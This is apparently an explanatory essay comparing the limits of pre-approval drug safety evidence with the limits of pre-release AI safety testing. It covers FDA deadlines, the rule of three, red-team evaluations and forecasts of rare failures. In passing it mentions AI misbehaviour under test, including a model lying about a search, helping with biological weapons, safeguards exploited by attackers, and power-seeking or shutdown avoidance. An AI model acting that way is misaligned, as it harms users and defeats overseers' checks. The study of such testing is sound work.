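In their 2012 follow-up, Carpenter and colleagues first showed that the deadlines had affected the timing of FDA decisions. Under the law, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when its deadline fell, as in the fourth. Before the law, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth. Approvals of standard drugs bunched in the twelfth month at first, then in the tenth after the deadline moved there.

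Carpenter and colleagues then looked at what happened to 337 of the drugs after approval. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. These figures are adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of existing drugs for the disease and the company's experience. Based on data on the FDA's advisory committees, they suspect that an approaching deadline cuts short the final discussions about the label and how to manage risks. If so, a less hurried review would have put some of the later warnings on the first label.

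The bunching of approvals near deadlines is convincing evidence that the FDA hurried some decisions. The evidence of harm is less certain because it comes from a small number of warnings and withdrawals. Downing and colleagues also found more safety events after near-deadline approvals, but they studied many of the same drugs.

FDA officials took a different view in Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. Priority review and a boxed warning at approval predicted later boxed warnings or safety withdrawals, but other easily measured facts about a review generally did not. The officials concluded that reviewers might not be able to prevent these events with the data they have.

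Unofficial deadlines can also have an effect. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that about 15% of US approvals came in December, although the FDA has no year-end quota and closes its financial year in September. In a sample from Europe and Asia, the share was 21%. Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year.

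Cohen and colleagues checked whether other differences explained the extra reported harm from drugs approved in December. These drugs were no more novel than the others, and adjusting for the size of their markets made no difference. Companies were also not timing risky applications for the end of the year, since drugs whose review was due to finish in December had no more reported harm than the rest. This is fairly good evidence that rushing itself causes harm. However, the 95% interval for the US estimate just reaches zero, and the study relies on reports from patients, doctors and companies instead of FDA decisions.

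### Programmes for selected drugs

Besides priority review and accelerated approval, the FDA has two programmes that speed up drugs for serious conditions. Fast track is for drugs that meet an unmet need, and breakthrough therapy is for drugs that look much better than existing treatments in early trials.

Sana Mostaghim, Joshua Gagne and Aaron Kesselheim (2017) compared drugs from expedited programmes with ordinary ones, as Brennan (2017) reported in *Expedited Approval Pathways Associated With Increased Safety-Related Label Changes, Study Finds*. Of the 382 new drugs they started with, 135 had gone through an expedited programme. They matched 96 of these, each with a non-expedited drug in the same class that was approved within three years of it. The expedited drugs had 0.94 safety-related label changes a year, 38% more than the 0.68 for the matched drugs.

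Most label changes are minor, so the result for boxed warnings and contraindications matters more. The expedited drugs had 48% more changes to these sections, though *Speed vs safety in the FDA's new drug approvals* (Doshi 2017) gives a wide range of 7% to 106%. Only 3 of the 67 changes to boxed warnings described a lower risk. Pairing drugs by class removes some of the differences between the two groups but not all, because drugs of the same class may still go to patients who are not equally ill.

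FDA staff later reviewed this study and four others in *Expedited approval programs and potential impact on drug postmarketing safety-related actions*, by Moureaud, Kidd and Jones. All five found more, earlier or more serious safety actions in at least one expedited programme. In one study, 7 of 23 cancer drugs with accelerated approval gained a new warning, compared with 1 of 32 with regular approval. But biologics with priority review had fewer boxed warnings, other warnings and withdrawals than biologics without it. Moureaud and colleagues judged that none of these findings could prove a causal link.

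The breakthrough programme appears to have shortened clinical development by 23% without changing the drugs' later safety, according to *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2026). Patients on a breakthrough drug were no more likely to have an adverse reaction than patients on a matched drug outside the programme, as UCLA Anderson Review explains. Downing and colleagues similarly found that drugs with short reviews had fewer safety events than the rest. Accelerated approval, the programme that lets a drug onto the market with less complete evidence of benefit, has the most consistent record of later safety problems.

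### Cancer drugs and drugs for rare diseases

Mooghali and colleagues studied the 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. By April 2025, 36 of them (69.2%) had been subject to at least one safety action. Most of these actions were lesser warnings, with 33 drugs gaining an entry in the "warnings and precautions" section of the label. Six drugs received a new boxed warning, four had a safety communication issued about them, and two left the market for safety reasons. For the 36 affected drugs, the median time to the first action was 2.2 years.

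The 69.2% rate is close to the rate for new drugs in general, since Pinnow and colleagues found safety-related label changes for about 70% of them. The more serious events, which were boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals, affected at most 12 of the 52 cancer drugs (23%), and fewer if any drug had more than one. Doernberg and colleagues found the same share among all new products. The share for cancer drugs may still rise, because they had between about 4 and 14 years of follow-up, against a median of 12 for products in general. Mooghali and colleagues also had no comparison group of cancer drugs with regular approval.

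Fan and colleagues studied drugs for rare diseases. About 84% of these drugs came through at least one expedited programme, yet the share with a safety-related label change was also about 70%. Most of the severe events were stronger versions of existing boxed warnings.

### Weaker evidence, riskier drugs or closer watching?

Expedited drugs may get more warnings because people watch them more closely. For some of the cancer drugs, the FDA required safety analyses in the studies meant to confirm their benefit. Of those 13 drugs, 12 (92.3%) later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the 39 others (61.5%). Mooghali and colleagues suggest that looking for harm helps to find it. That is plausible, but the FDA may have required the analyses for drugs it was already worried about. The group is also small, and one fewer safety action would have lowered its share to 85%.

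Another of their results is harder to attribute to unsafe drugs. Of the 33 drugs whose first approved use later earned full approval, 26 gained new warnings, compared with only 3 of the 11 whose first use was withdrawn. This is probably because doctors kept using the fully approved drugs and researchers kept studying them. Begosh and colleagues likewise found that drugs with many early prescriptions were more likely to receive a boxed warning. To the extent that closer monitoring explains the difference in warnings between fast and slow approvals, the slower drugs are no safer, and some of their harms have gone unnoticed.

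Expedited drugs may also be riskier to begin with. Most are for serious illnesses, for which FDA officials quoted by RAPS say "a greater degree of inherent risk is medically acceptable". If so, drugs that reviewers already knew to be dangerous should have more safety problems later, and the data fit this. Among the drugs for rare diseases, 23 of the 63 that had a boxed warning at approval (37%) later had a severe event, compared with 8 of the 151 that had none (5%). In the cancer group, 4 of 12 drugs with an existing boxed warning later received a new one, compared with 2 of 40 without.

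In a simple comparison, drugs for rare diseases that had priority review had more severe events. When Fan and colleagues considered all the characteristics together, the ones that stood out were an existing boxed warning and approval for long-term use. Part of the gap between drugs with and without a boxed warning comes from how events were counted, since only an existing warning can be strengthened. Even so, the drug's risk seems to account for some of what people blame on speed.

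Limited evidence at approval also contributes to later safety changes, beyond what closer monitoring or riskier drugs can fully explain. *Expedited approval of cancer drugs without randomized controlled trials* (Shepshelovich and Amir, 2018) discusses cancer drugs that the FDA approved without a trial comparing randomly assigned groups. Their labels were more likely to need later changes for common side effects, which a comparison group helps to reveal. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* compares early and updated reports of randomized cancer trials. Drugs tended to look less harmful, relative to the treatments they were tested against, in the early reports than in the updated ones. Both reports describe the same trial, so sicker patients can't explain the difference.

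It is less clear what counts as thin evidence. The number of patients studied may not be the best measure, since a study summarised in Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval, But Not Other Expedited Programs, Associated With More Postmarket Safety* found that smaller safety databases were generally not associated with more events. For a drug approved on a substitute measure or without a randomised trial, it is reasonable to start with an estimate somewhat above one quarter, the share of new drugs that have a serious safety event. Doubling the estimate would go too far, because the doubled rate that Downing and colleagues found after accelerated approval rests on a small group, and the newer cancer drugs have so far had no more serious events than other drugs. On this record, a quick review of complete evidence is not a reason to raise the estimate.

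## Why does the evidence before approval miss these risks?

Even a careful review of complete evidence will miss some risks. Far fewer people take a drug before approval than after it, so a rare harm may not appear before approval. Trials also differ from ordinary use in ways that enrolling more patients would not fix.

### What zero cases can rule out

Suppose nobody in a drug's trials had liver failure. How reassuring that is depends on how many people took the drug. Let p be the true chance that a patient on the drug gets liver failure, and n the number of patients. Each patient has a 1 − p chance of avoiding it. If one patient's result does not affect another's, the chance that all n avoid it is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The next step is to find the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

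(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If none of the n patients in a drug's trials has a particular side effect, the true rate of that side effect is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, at least one case would appear in trials of n patients more than 95% of the time. The rule applies to any series of independent tests, including tests of an AI model.

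| Patients, none with the event | Upper limit on the true rate | Cases per million users at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% (1 in 33) | 30,000 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% (1 in 500) | 2,000 |
| 1,787 | 0.168% (1 in 596) | about 1,680 |

The shortcut is accurate even in the first row, where the exact answer is 2.95%. The last row uses 1,787 people, the median number who took a new medicine before its approval in the European Union in recent years, excluding medicines for rare diseases. If none of them had liver failure, the drug could still cause about 1,680 cases in every million users. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 20 million Americans took at least one of the five drugs withdrawn from the market between September 1997 and September 1998, or about four million people per drug. At the upper limit of 1,680 cases per million, that many users would have about 6,700 cases.

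The limit is a worst case, and the true rate may be zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. No patient in any of the series lost a limb or died because of a blood vessel injury, but the upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12%. The limits were higher for smaller series because those series provided less evidence of safety, not necessarily because the operation was more dangerous.

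*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that confusing the limit with an estimate can cause trouble later. If none of twenty serious harms occurred among 1,787 people, the rule gives a limit of 1,680 cases per million for all twenty combined, because there were also zero cases in the combined count. Someone who tried to be cautious by assuming 1,680 cases per million for each harm and adding them up would get 33,600.

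A best estimate needs a prior, which is an assumption about which rates were plausible before the trials. Two standard priors meant to express ignorance give different estimates for the same 1,787 people, about 560 and 280 cases per million. The paper recommends building in what people already know, such as whether similar drugs damage the liver. Drug safety staff don't always have that option. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance calls for them to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects found only after approval, which can make a very rare effect look more common than it is.

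If a drug harms 1 in 1,000 patients, there is a 17% chance that none of 1,787 people will be harmed (0.999^1787). If it harms 1 in 10,000, the chance is 84%, though the drug would still harm about 100 of a million later users. Even if one of the 1,787 people does have liver failure, it could easily have another cause.

### How many people take a drug before approval?

The main international standard is ICH E1, a guideline that regulators and drug companies from the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on in 1994. It covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. The US edition, FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), calls for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug, including those who took it only briefly. Usually 300 to 600 should have taken it for six months, and 100 for a year.

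These group sizes are suited to detecting fairly common harms. The trials should give a good picture of side effects that affect about 1% of patients within three months. The six-month group is meant to reveal delayed effects that occur in 0.5% to 5% of patients. If none of the 100 people treated for a year has a serious event, the true one-year rate is probably no higher than 3% (first row of the table above). That could still mean 30,000 cases a year among a million long-term users.

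The guideline does not require trials to characterise events that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. If doctors discover, two years after approval, a harm that affects 1 in 5,000 patients, the trials may still have met all the guideline's requirements.

A company may need more patients or longer studies than usual if animal tests or similar drugs point to a late-developing harm, if the drug's benefit is small, or if the drug might increase the rate of an illness already common among its users. It may need fewer patients if the disease is rare. The six-month target is also based on the observation that most side effects first appear within a few months of starting treatment, although the guideline describes the evidence on timing as incomplete.

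*Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers the 498 new medicines that the EU approved from 2011 to 2023. It counts each medicine's safety population, meaning everyone who received at least one dose. The median was 1,787 people for 322 ordinary medicines and 333 for 176 orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. If none of 333 people has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be 0.9%. The median was 588 for cancer medicines and 9,772 for vaccines, which healthy people take. About half of all the medicines had a safety population of fewer than 1,000.

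The yearly median fell from about 1,900 people in 2011 to mostly under 900 from 2017 onwards, at least partly because the mix of medicines changed. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) covered 200 medicines approved from 2000 to 2010. About a fifth were classed as orphan medicines, compared with 35% in the newer study. The median for ordinary medicines in that earlier study was 1,708, so their typical safety population hardly changed between the two periods.

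Bouwman and colleagues also report that the share of ordinary long-term medicines that fell short of the guideline rose from 20% to 46%, using a minimum of 1,000 people in total instead of the guideline's 1,500. This rise may mostly reflect a change in how companies or regulators report exposure. For 57 of the 154 long-term medicines, the researchers could not extract the number of people treated for six months, and they counted these as falling short. Only 14 are known to have had fewer than 300 people treated for that long. In the earlier study, the six-month number was missing for only 6 of 84 medicines.

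In the newer study, the 42 medicines that had left the market had a median safety population of 1,710 people, compared with 947 for those still on sale, but the difference was not statistically significant. We can't learn much about safety from this comparison, because 41 of the 42 left for commercial reasons. The exception was Picato, a skin gel whose problem had little to do with the number of people in its trials.

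### What a larger trial would not fix

The rule of three assumes that trial participants resemble the people who will use the drug and take it in the same way. If nobody in the trials took the drug long enough to be harmed, n for that harm is effectively zero, and the rule sets no limit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers, therefore advises them to ask of any report of zero harms how thoroughly anyone looked, in how many patients, and for how long.

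Trials that treat and follow people only briefly can miss harms that take longer to appear. Picato treated actinic keratosis, a skin condition. In trials, 1,165 people used it for at most three days. The EU approved it in 2012, and it left the market in 2020 after evidence linked it to a higher incidence of skin cancer. Trials with ten times as many people would probably still have missed a cancer risk if they had treated and followed them just as briefly.

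The best-known case is rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, which more than 80 million people took between 1999 and 2004. A trial called APPROVe tested whether it could stop growths in the colon from coming back. In the trial, 1,287 people took rofecoxib and 1,299 took a placebo, with an average follow-up of about two and a half years (*NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction*). The rofecoxib group had 46 harmful events caused by blood clots, compared with 26 in the placebo group (*A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*). The maker withdrew the drug in 2004.

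The rofecoxib group had about 16 extra events per 1,000 patients, far more than the 1 in 1,000 that ICH E1 treats as rare. The group was also smaller than the guideline's 1,500 patients, so a trial of ordinary size could find this harm, but only with a placebo group and years of treatment.

British medical records also suggest that the length of treatment mattered. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, compared people taking rofecoxib with people who had stopped more than six months earlier. The rate of heart attack, stroke or heart failure was 5% higher among those who had taken it continuously for a month or less, which could easily be chance. The rate was 28% higher among those who had taken it for three to six months and 25% higher among those who had taken it for longer,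 and neither increase is likely to be chance.

The choice of comparison also mattered. In another trial, VIGOR, 18 of 4,047 people on rofecoxib had a non-fatal heart attack, compared with 4 of 4,029 on naproxen, an older painkiller. Without a placebo group, the trial could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks, naproxen prevented them, or both. A larger trial of the same two drugs would have measured the difference more precisely but still not explained it.

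Estimates of the total harm from rofecoxib vary widely. David Graham, an FDA drug safety scientist, told the US Senate that as many as 139,000 Americans may have had serious side effects (Los Angeles Times, 2004). Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million extra cases worldwide, or 16 per 1,000 among 80 million users. That is probably too high, since many users must have taken the drug for much less time than the trial patients did.

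Trials tend to enrol people who have the disease and not much else, while ordinary patients often have several illnesses and take several medicines. Cisapride, sold in the United States as Propulsid, treated night-time heartburn. FDA (2000) announced that by the end of 1999 it had received 341 reports of abnormal heart rhythms in people taking the drug, including 80 deaths. Most of these people were taking other medicines or had illnesses that raised the risk. Janssen Pharmaceutica (2000), the maker, reported that about 85% had known risk factors.

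Some drugs slow the breakdown of cisapride in the body, so an ordinary dose builds up to a dangerous level. Suppose 36 of 1,787 trial patients, or 2%, also take such a drug, and none of the 1,787 has a rhythm problem. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the risk is 3/36, or about 8%, for patients taking both drugs, even though it is below 0.2% for the whole group. If the company had excluded all such patients, the trial could not set a limit for them, even with another 10,000 patients enrolled under the same rules.

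**Unapproved use.** Doctors in the United States may prescribe an approved drug for purposes or patients the FDA has not approved. The agency approved cisapride in 1993 for adults only, but many paediatricians gave it to babies with reflux, a common digestive problem that most outgrow by their first birthday. Willman (2000), a Los Angeles Times investigation of seven withdrawn drugs, found that the FDA had told the company in August 1996 that cisapride was "not approvable" for children. The agency did not make this public, so parents and doctors did not know.

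By the time the drug left pharmacies in 2000, the FDA had received reports of 24 deaths among children under six who had taken it. These reports do not prove that the drug caused the deaths, but a larger trial in adults with heartburn would not have shown whether it was safe for infants. The FDA also underestimated evidence it already had. Before approval, one of its reviewers noted heart rate and rhythm disorders in 48 of 1,993 trial patients and judged the risk to be very low.

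The rule of three applies to events that nobody in the trials had. Heart attacks are common enough that some patients will have one whether or not they take the drug, so researchers have to work out whether the drug adds to the usual number, which is much harder.

Duijnhoven and colleagues give the example of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. A 2007 analysis of its trials put the rate of heart attacks at about 36 per 10,000 patients in the comparison groups and estimated that the drug raised the odds by 43%. Whether or not that estimate was right, an increase of this size would be very hard to detect in a normal safety population. Among 1,500 patients, the expected number of heart attacks would be about five without the drug and about eight with it, and chance alone often produces a difference of three. A trial would need about 30,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting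 the increase.

Large effects are much easier to see. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculated how many patients each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting increases of different sizes.

| Effect of the drug on the risk | Patients per group if the usual rate is 1 in 1,000 | Patients per group if the usual rate is 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 23,511 | 117,697 |
| Triples it | 7,832 | 39,228 |
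| Five times as high | 2,934 | 14,707 |
| Ten times as high | 1,059 | 5,323 |

A big enough trial could solve this problem, unlike the others, but no company is likely to enrol 60,000 people before approval to check for one side effect. Reports from doctors after approval are not much help either, because a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller or a diabetes drug.

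### Noisy evidence and biased evidence

Early evidence can be wrong because of noise or bias, and adding patients to a trial reduces only the noise. Similarly, averaging ten readings from a bathroom scale gives a good answer if each reading is randomly up to a kilo too high or too low. If the scale always reads two kilos light, the average will be two kilos light as well, and the extra readings will only make its owner more confident in the wrong weight.

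One study of cisapride is a good example of noise. It followed almost 37,000 patients in Britain and Canada and found no clear excess of serious heart rhythm problems, according to *Systematic review*, which covers cisapride and related drugs. But so few patients had these problems that the data were compatible with anything from a fifth of the usual risk to nearly ten times as much (the 95% interval for the relative risk was 0.2 to 9.8). A larger study would have narrowed that range.

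Bias is harder to detect because doing so requires comparing the first measurement with a later, better one. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* (July 2026) makes this comparison for 99 cancer trials, using early and updated reports from each. All but two of the trials supported regular rather than accelerated approvals, so the result is not limited to drugs that the FDA approved on thin evidence.

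For each trial, the researchers compared the odds of a side effect on the new treatment with the odds in the control group, in both the early report and the latest one. They did this for severe side effects, which are grade 3 or higher on a standard scale of intensity, and for serious adverse events, which have grave consequences such as a hospital stay or death. The two categories overlap, but a very low blood count, for example, can be severe without being serious if the patient never needs to go to hospital.

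The relative odds of severe side effects were about 9.5% higher in the later report than in the early one (95% interval 3.8% to 15.6%). This is a modest change. If 40% of patients on the new treatment had a severe side effect in the early report, the later figure would be about 42%, assuming no change in the control group. The estimated rise in serious adverse events was 6%, which was not statistically significant (the interval ran from a 3% fall to a 17% rise).

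Early reports seem to have been biased towards making new treatments look safer than later reports did. For severe side effects, the estimate moved up in 78 of 103 comparisons and down in 25. If the early reports were only noisy, both directions would be about equally likely, and a split this uneven would be extremely unlikely.

The cause is less certain. Patients often take a new cancer drug for longer than the control group takes its treatment, which leaves more time for anything to go wrong, including infections and illnesses unrelated to the drug. The results are consistent with this, since severe events of any cause rose by 16% relative to the control group, while those that investigators attributed to treatment rose by only 5%, which was not significant. But investigators may also be too quick to call late, unexpected side effects unrelated to the drug. The study used totals for each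 group instead of records for each patient, so it can't distinguish a drug that becomes more harmful over time from one that patients take for longer.

The researchers had to leave out 230 of 329 eligible trials because no updated report was available. They suggest that trials with unremarkable safety results may be less likely to have an updated report, and conclude that the true increase may be larger than the one they found. But if they are right about which trials are missing, including those trials would lower the average, and the true increase would be smaller. The increase in serious adverse events was smaller for more recently approved drugs, though newer trials have had less time to produce late results.

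If early evidence is noisy, it is enough to widen the range around the reported figure, but if it is biased, the figure itself should be adjusted. For a new cancer drug, it would be reasonable to raise the relative odds of severe side effects in an early report by up to a tenth, and by less if the patients had already been followed for several years.

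## How much can testing before release rule out for an AI model?

AI tests share the two weaknesses of drug trials. Developers may run too few tests to catch a rare failure, and the tests may differ from real use in ways that more testing won't fix. How much either weakness matters depends on what the developer wants to establish.

### Three kinds of safety finding

Some findings are about how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, for example by lying to a user about whether it ran a search. These are the closest match to a drug's side-effect rate, with messages in place of patients. Most messages cause no trouble, and testers want to know the share that cause trouble.

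Capability findings are about whether a model can do something dangerous at all, such as give real help with a biological weapon. One clear success shows that it can, but repeated failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that clean results are almost no evidence that a model lacks an ability it rarely shows, however many prompts the testers try. The nearest question about a drug is whether the compound is poisonous at any dose, not what share of patients it harms.

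Safeguard findings are about whether a model's refusals and filters work against people who look for ways around them and share what they find. Drug trials have no real equivalent, since patients don't look for the most harmful combination of pills. A weakness that ordinary users would run into once in a million messages may work almost every time once someone has published how to exploit it.

Tests of safeguards are also harder to count. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last answer, Kaur counts that as one trial. One such trial can still be very informative. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of weak safeguards and 10% of strong ones, and a new safeguard is equally likely to be weak or strong. If the team fails to break it, the chance that it is weak falls from 50% to 10%. But if the team also breaks 85% of strong safeguards, the chance falls only to 40%. To interpret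 a report that a red team found nothing, readers need to know how often the same method succeeds against models known to be unsafe, and how often against acceptable ones. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build unsafe reference models but almost never publish how often the method succeeds against them.

### A thousand clean tests and a billion messages

The rule of three applies to misbehaviour in ordinary use as it does to patients. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.3%, it would fail 3 million times in a billion messages.

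| Independent tests, none failed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per billion messages at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1.4 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 100 |

The first row is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the third is the size of the largest of eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed. A model that fails once in 100 prompts has only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520, so a clean result is good evidence against a failure rate that high. The chance is 59% for a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts and 95% for one that fails once in 10,000. Kaur concludes that existing suites are big enough to test for common harms but far too small to test for rare, catastrophic ones. This seems right, and more accurate than the claim Kaur disputes,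 that such tests are close to worthless.

The five drugs withdrawn from the US market in 1997 and 1998 had about four million users each. If about 1,800 people had tried each drug before approval, as is typical for a new medicine in Europe, there would have been about 2,200 later users for every person tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual test set for an AI model at hundreds to thousands of queries and daily use at billions. A model tested on a thousand queries and then sent a billion a day would receive a million queries for every test query in one day, and 70 million in ten weeks, the time between Anthropic's last two releases.

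A drug's safety population and an AI test set are often about the same size, so they rule out similar failure rates, but those rates apply to different numbers of later uses. The comparison is rough, because a patient may take a drug for months, while a message to an AI model takes seconds.

AI developers can cheaply run far more tests than drug companies can. OpenAI's method is to replay past conversations with a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used it to generate samples of 224,000 to 300,000 replies for some of their measurements. The ratio of 300,000 tests to a billion messages is about 1 to 3,300, close to the figure for drugs. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and a misbehaviour slightly rarer than that could still occur nearly 5,000 times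 in a billion messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

### Why thousands of tests may count as a few hundred

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, but test prompts often aren't. A developer may build a large test set by writing a few dozen templates and filling in the blanks. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next version too, so the second refusal adds little information.

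Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by a "design effect":

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of tests, m is the average size of a cluster of related tests, and ρ (rho) measures how alike results are within a cluster. The tests are independent if ρ is 0, and every test in a cluster gives the same result if ρ is 1.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 prompts made from 40 templates, with 25 prompts per template, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 1,000 prompts are worth about 294 independent ones. If the model passes them all, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%, or 10 million failures in a billion messages, instead of 0.3%. If ρ were 1, the prompts would be worth only 40 independent ones, and the limit would be about 7%. Kaur warns that putting the effective number into the rule of three is a shortcut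 and recommends a statistical model that includes the clustering directly, but the shortcut is good enough to show the size of the problem.

Measured design effects are often larger than the one in this example. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. With ρ at 0.258, the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Results for questions based on the same rule were so similar (ρ was about 0.9) that roughly 5,000 questions were equivalent to about 130 independent ones.

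Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar problem in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The true margin of error was about three times what it would be for independent questions. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, DROP was about as precise as a test with a ninth as many independent questions.

None of these three is a safety test, and dangerous failures may cluster more or less than ordinary mistakes do. If no prompt in a safety test produces a failure, the results have no variation from which to estimate ρ, so the developer has to use a value from another test or assume one.

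Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a cluster. They are still useful, because language models choose their words partly at random and may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the verdict from one answer per prompt with the majority verdict from 20. The two disagreed for about 7.5% of prompts. Repeating a prompt therefore measures the model's response to that prompt more accurately, but reveals little about untested prompts.

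Under the formula, the effective number of answers to one prompt approaches 1/ρ as more are collected, but never exceeds it. If ρ is 0.5, even a million answers are worth no more than two independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same item ten times, and on one test the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

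Published results don't always make clear what was counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's older Claude 2, which gave a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts led to a harmful response. The rate per response can't be worked out from the published numbers, and it matters because users receive individual responses.

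### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Testers learn more from repeated answers to a prompt if they use them to measure how close the prompt came to producing a failure. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used this idea to forecast failures in a much larger set of queries than they had tested.

The researchers begin with the "elicitation probability", the chance that a given query draws out a given behaviour. If a model refuses a harmful request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, the elicitation probability of compliance is 0.001, and the model would almost certainly pass a single test. The researchers can estimate this probability by sampling many answers, or calculate the chance of one specific answer directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to words.

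Jones and colleagues next look at the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, since most of the risk often comes from these. The more queries people send, the more extreme the worst one is likely to be. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, suggests that among the highest scores, each tenfold increase in the number of queries should raise the top score by about the same amount. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

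If we write the probability as 10 to the power of −k, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks k by the same proportion. For example, if the worst of 100 queries typically has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing out the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance, then k has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Continuing the pattern gives a forecast for queries that nobody has tested.

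| Number of queries | k | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A test that recorded only passes and failures would probably find no failures in the first 1,000 queries, but the elicitation probabilities show that the model is getting closer to failure as the number of queries grows.

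The same extrapolation gives the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which can be high even if each query is very unlikely to fail. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts of the worst request's probability of getting a harmful answer were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they forecast misuse across 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were that accurate.

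The average error was much larger, at a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). A simpler method that modelled all the queries, not just the most extreme, had an average error of a factor of about 250 (2.4 on the same scale) and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5 in a smaller, more realistic experiment, which counted any answer containing a key piece of harmful information instead of one exact wording.

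Jones and colleagues also gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power or avoid being shut down. The forecasts were fairly accurate here too, but a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

These errors are acceptable for a warning system, because a developer who learns that the worst query will probably work somewhere between 1 time in 6 and 1 time in 600 knows there is a problem to fix. But the errors are too large to support a precise promise of safety. The longest forecasts also covered roughly a thousandfold increase in queries or a little more, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion messages is a millionfold increase. The researchers expect the method to extend that far but have not checked it at that scale.

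The method also assumes that the test queries and the real queries are random draws from the same pool. Jones and colleagues ensured this by generating one large pool and splitting it. A real developer's test queries may be very different from the ones people send after release. Attackers change their approach when a request fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model. If the test set doesn't include the kind of query that turns out to be dangerous, its ten highest scores contain no information about that kind. The very short trials of Picato had the same problem.

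Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries. By two measures of wording and meaning, the harmful prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This gap is expected for tests that imitate attackers, and the prompts may resemble real attacks more closely than they resemble these queries. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

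### When a model can tell that it is being tested

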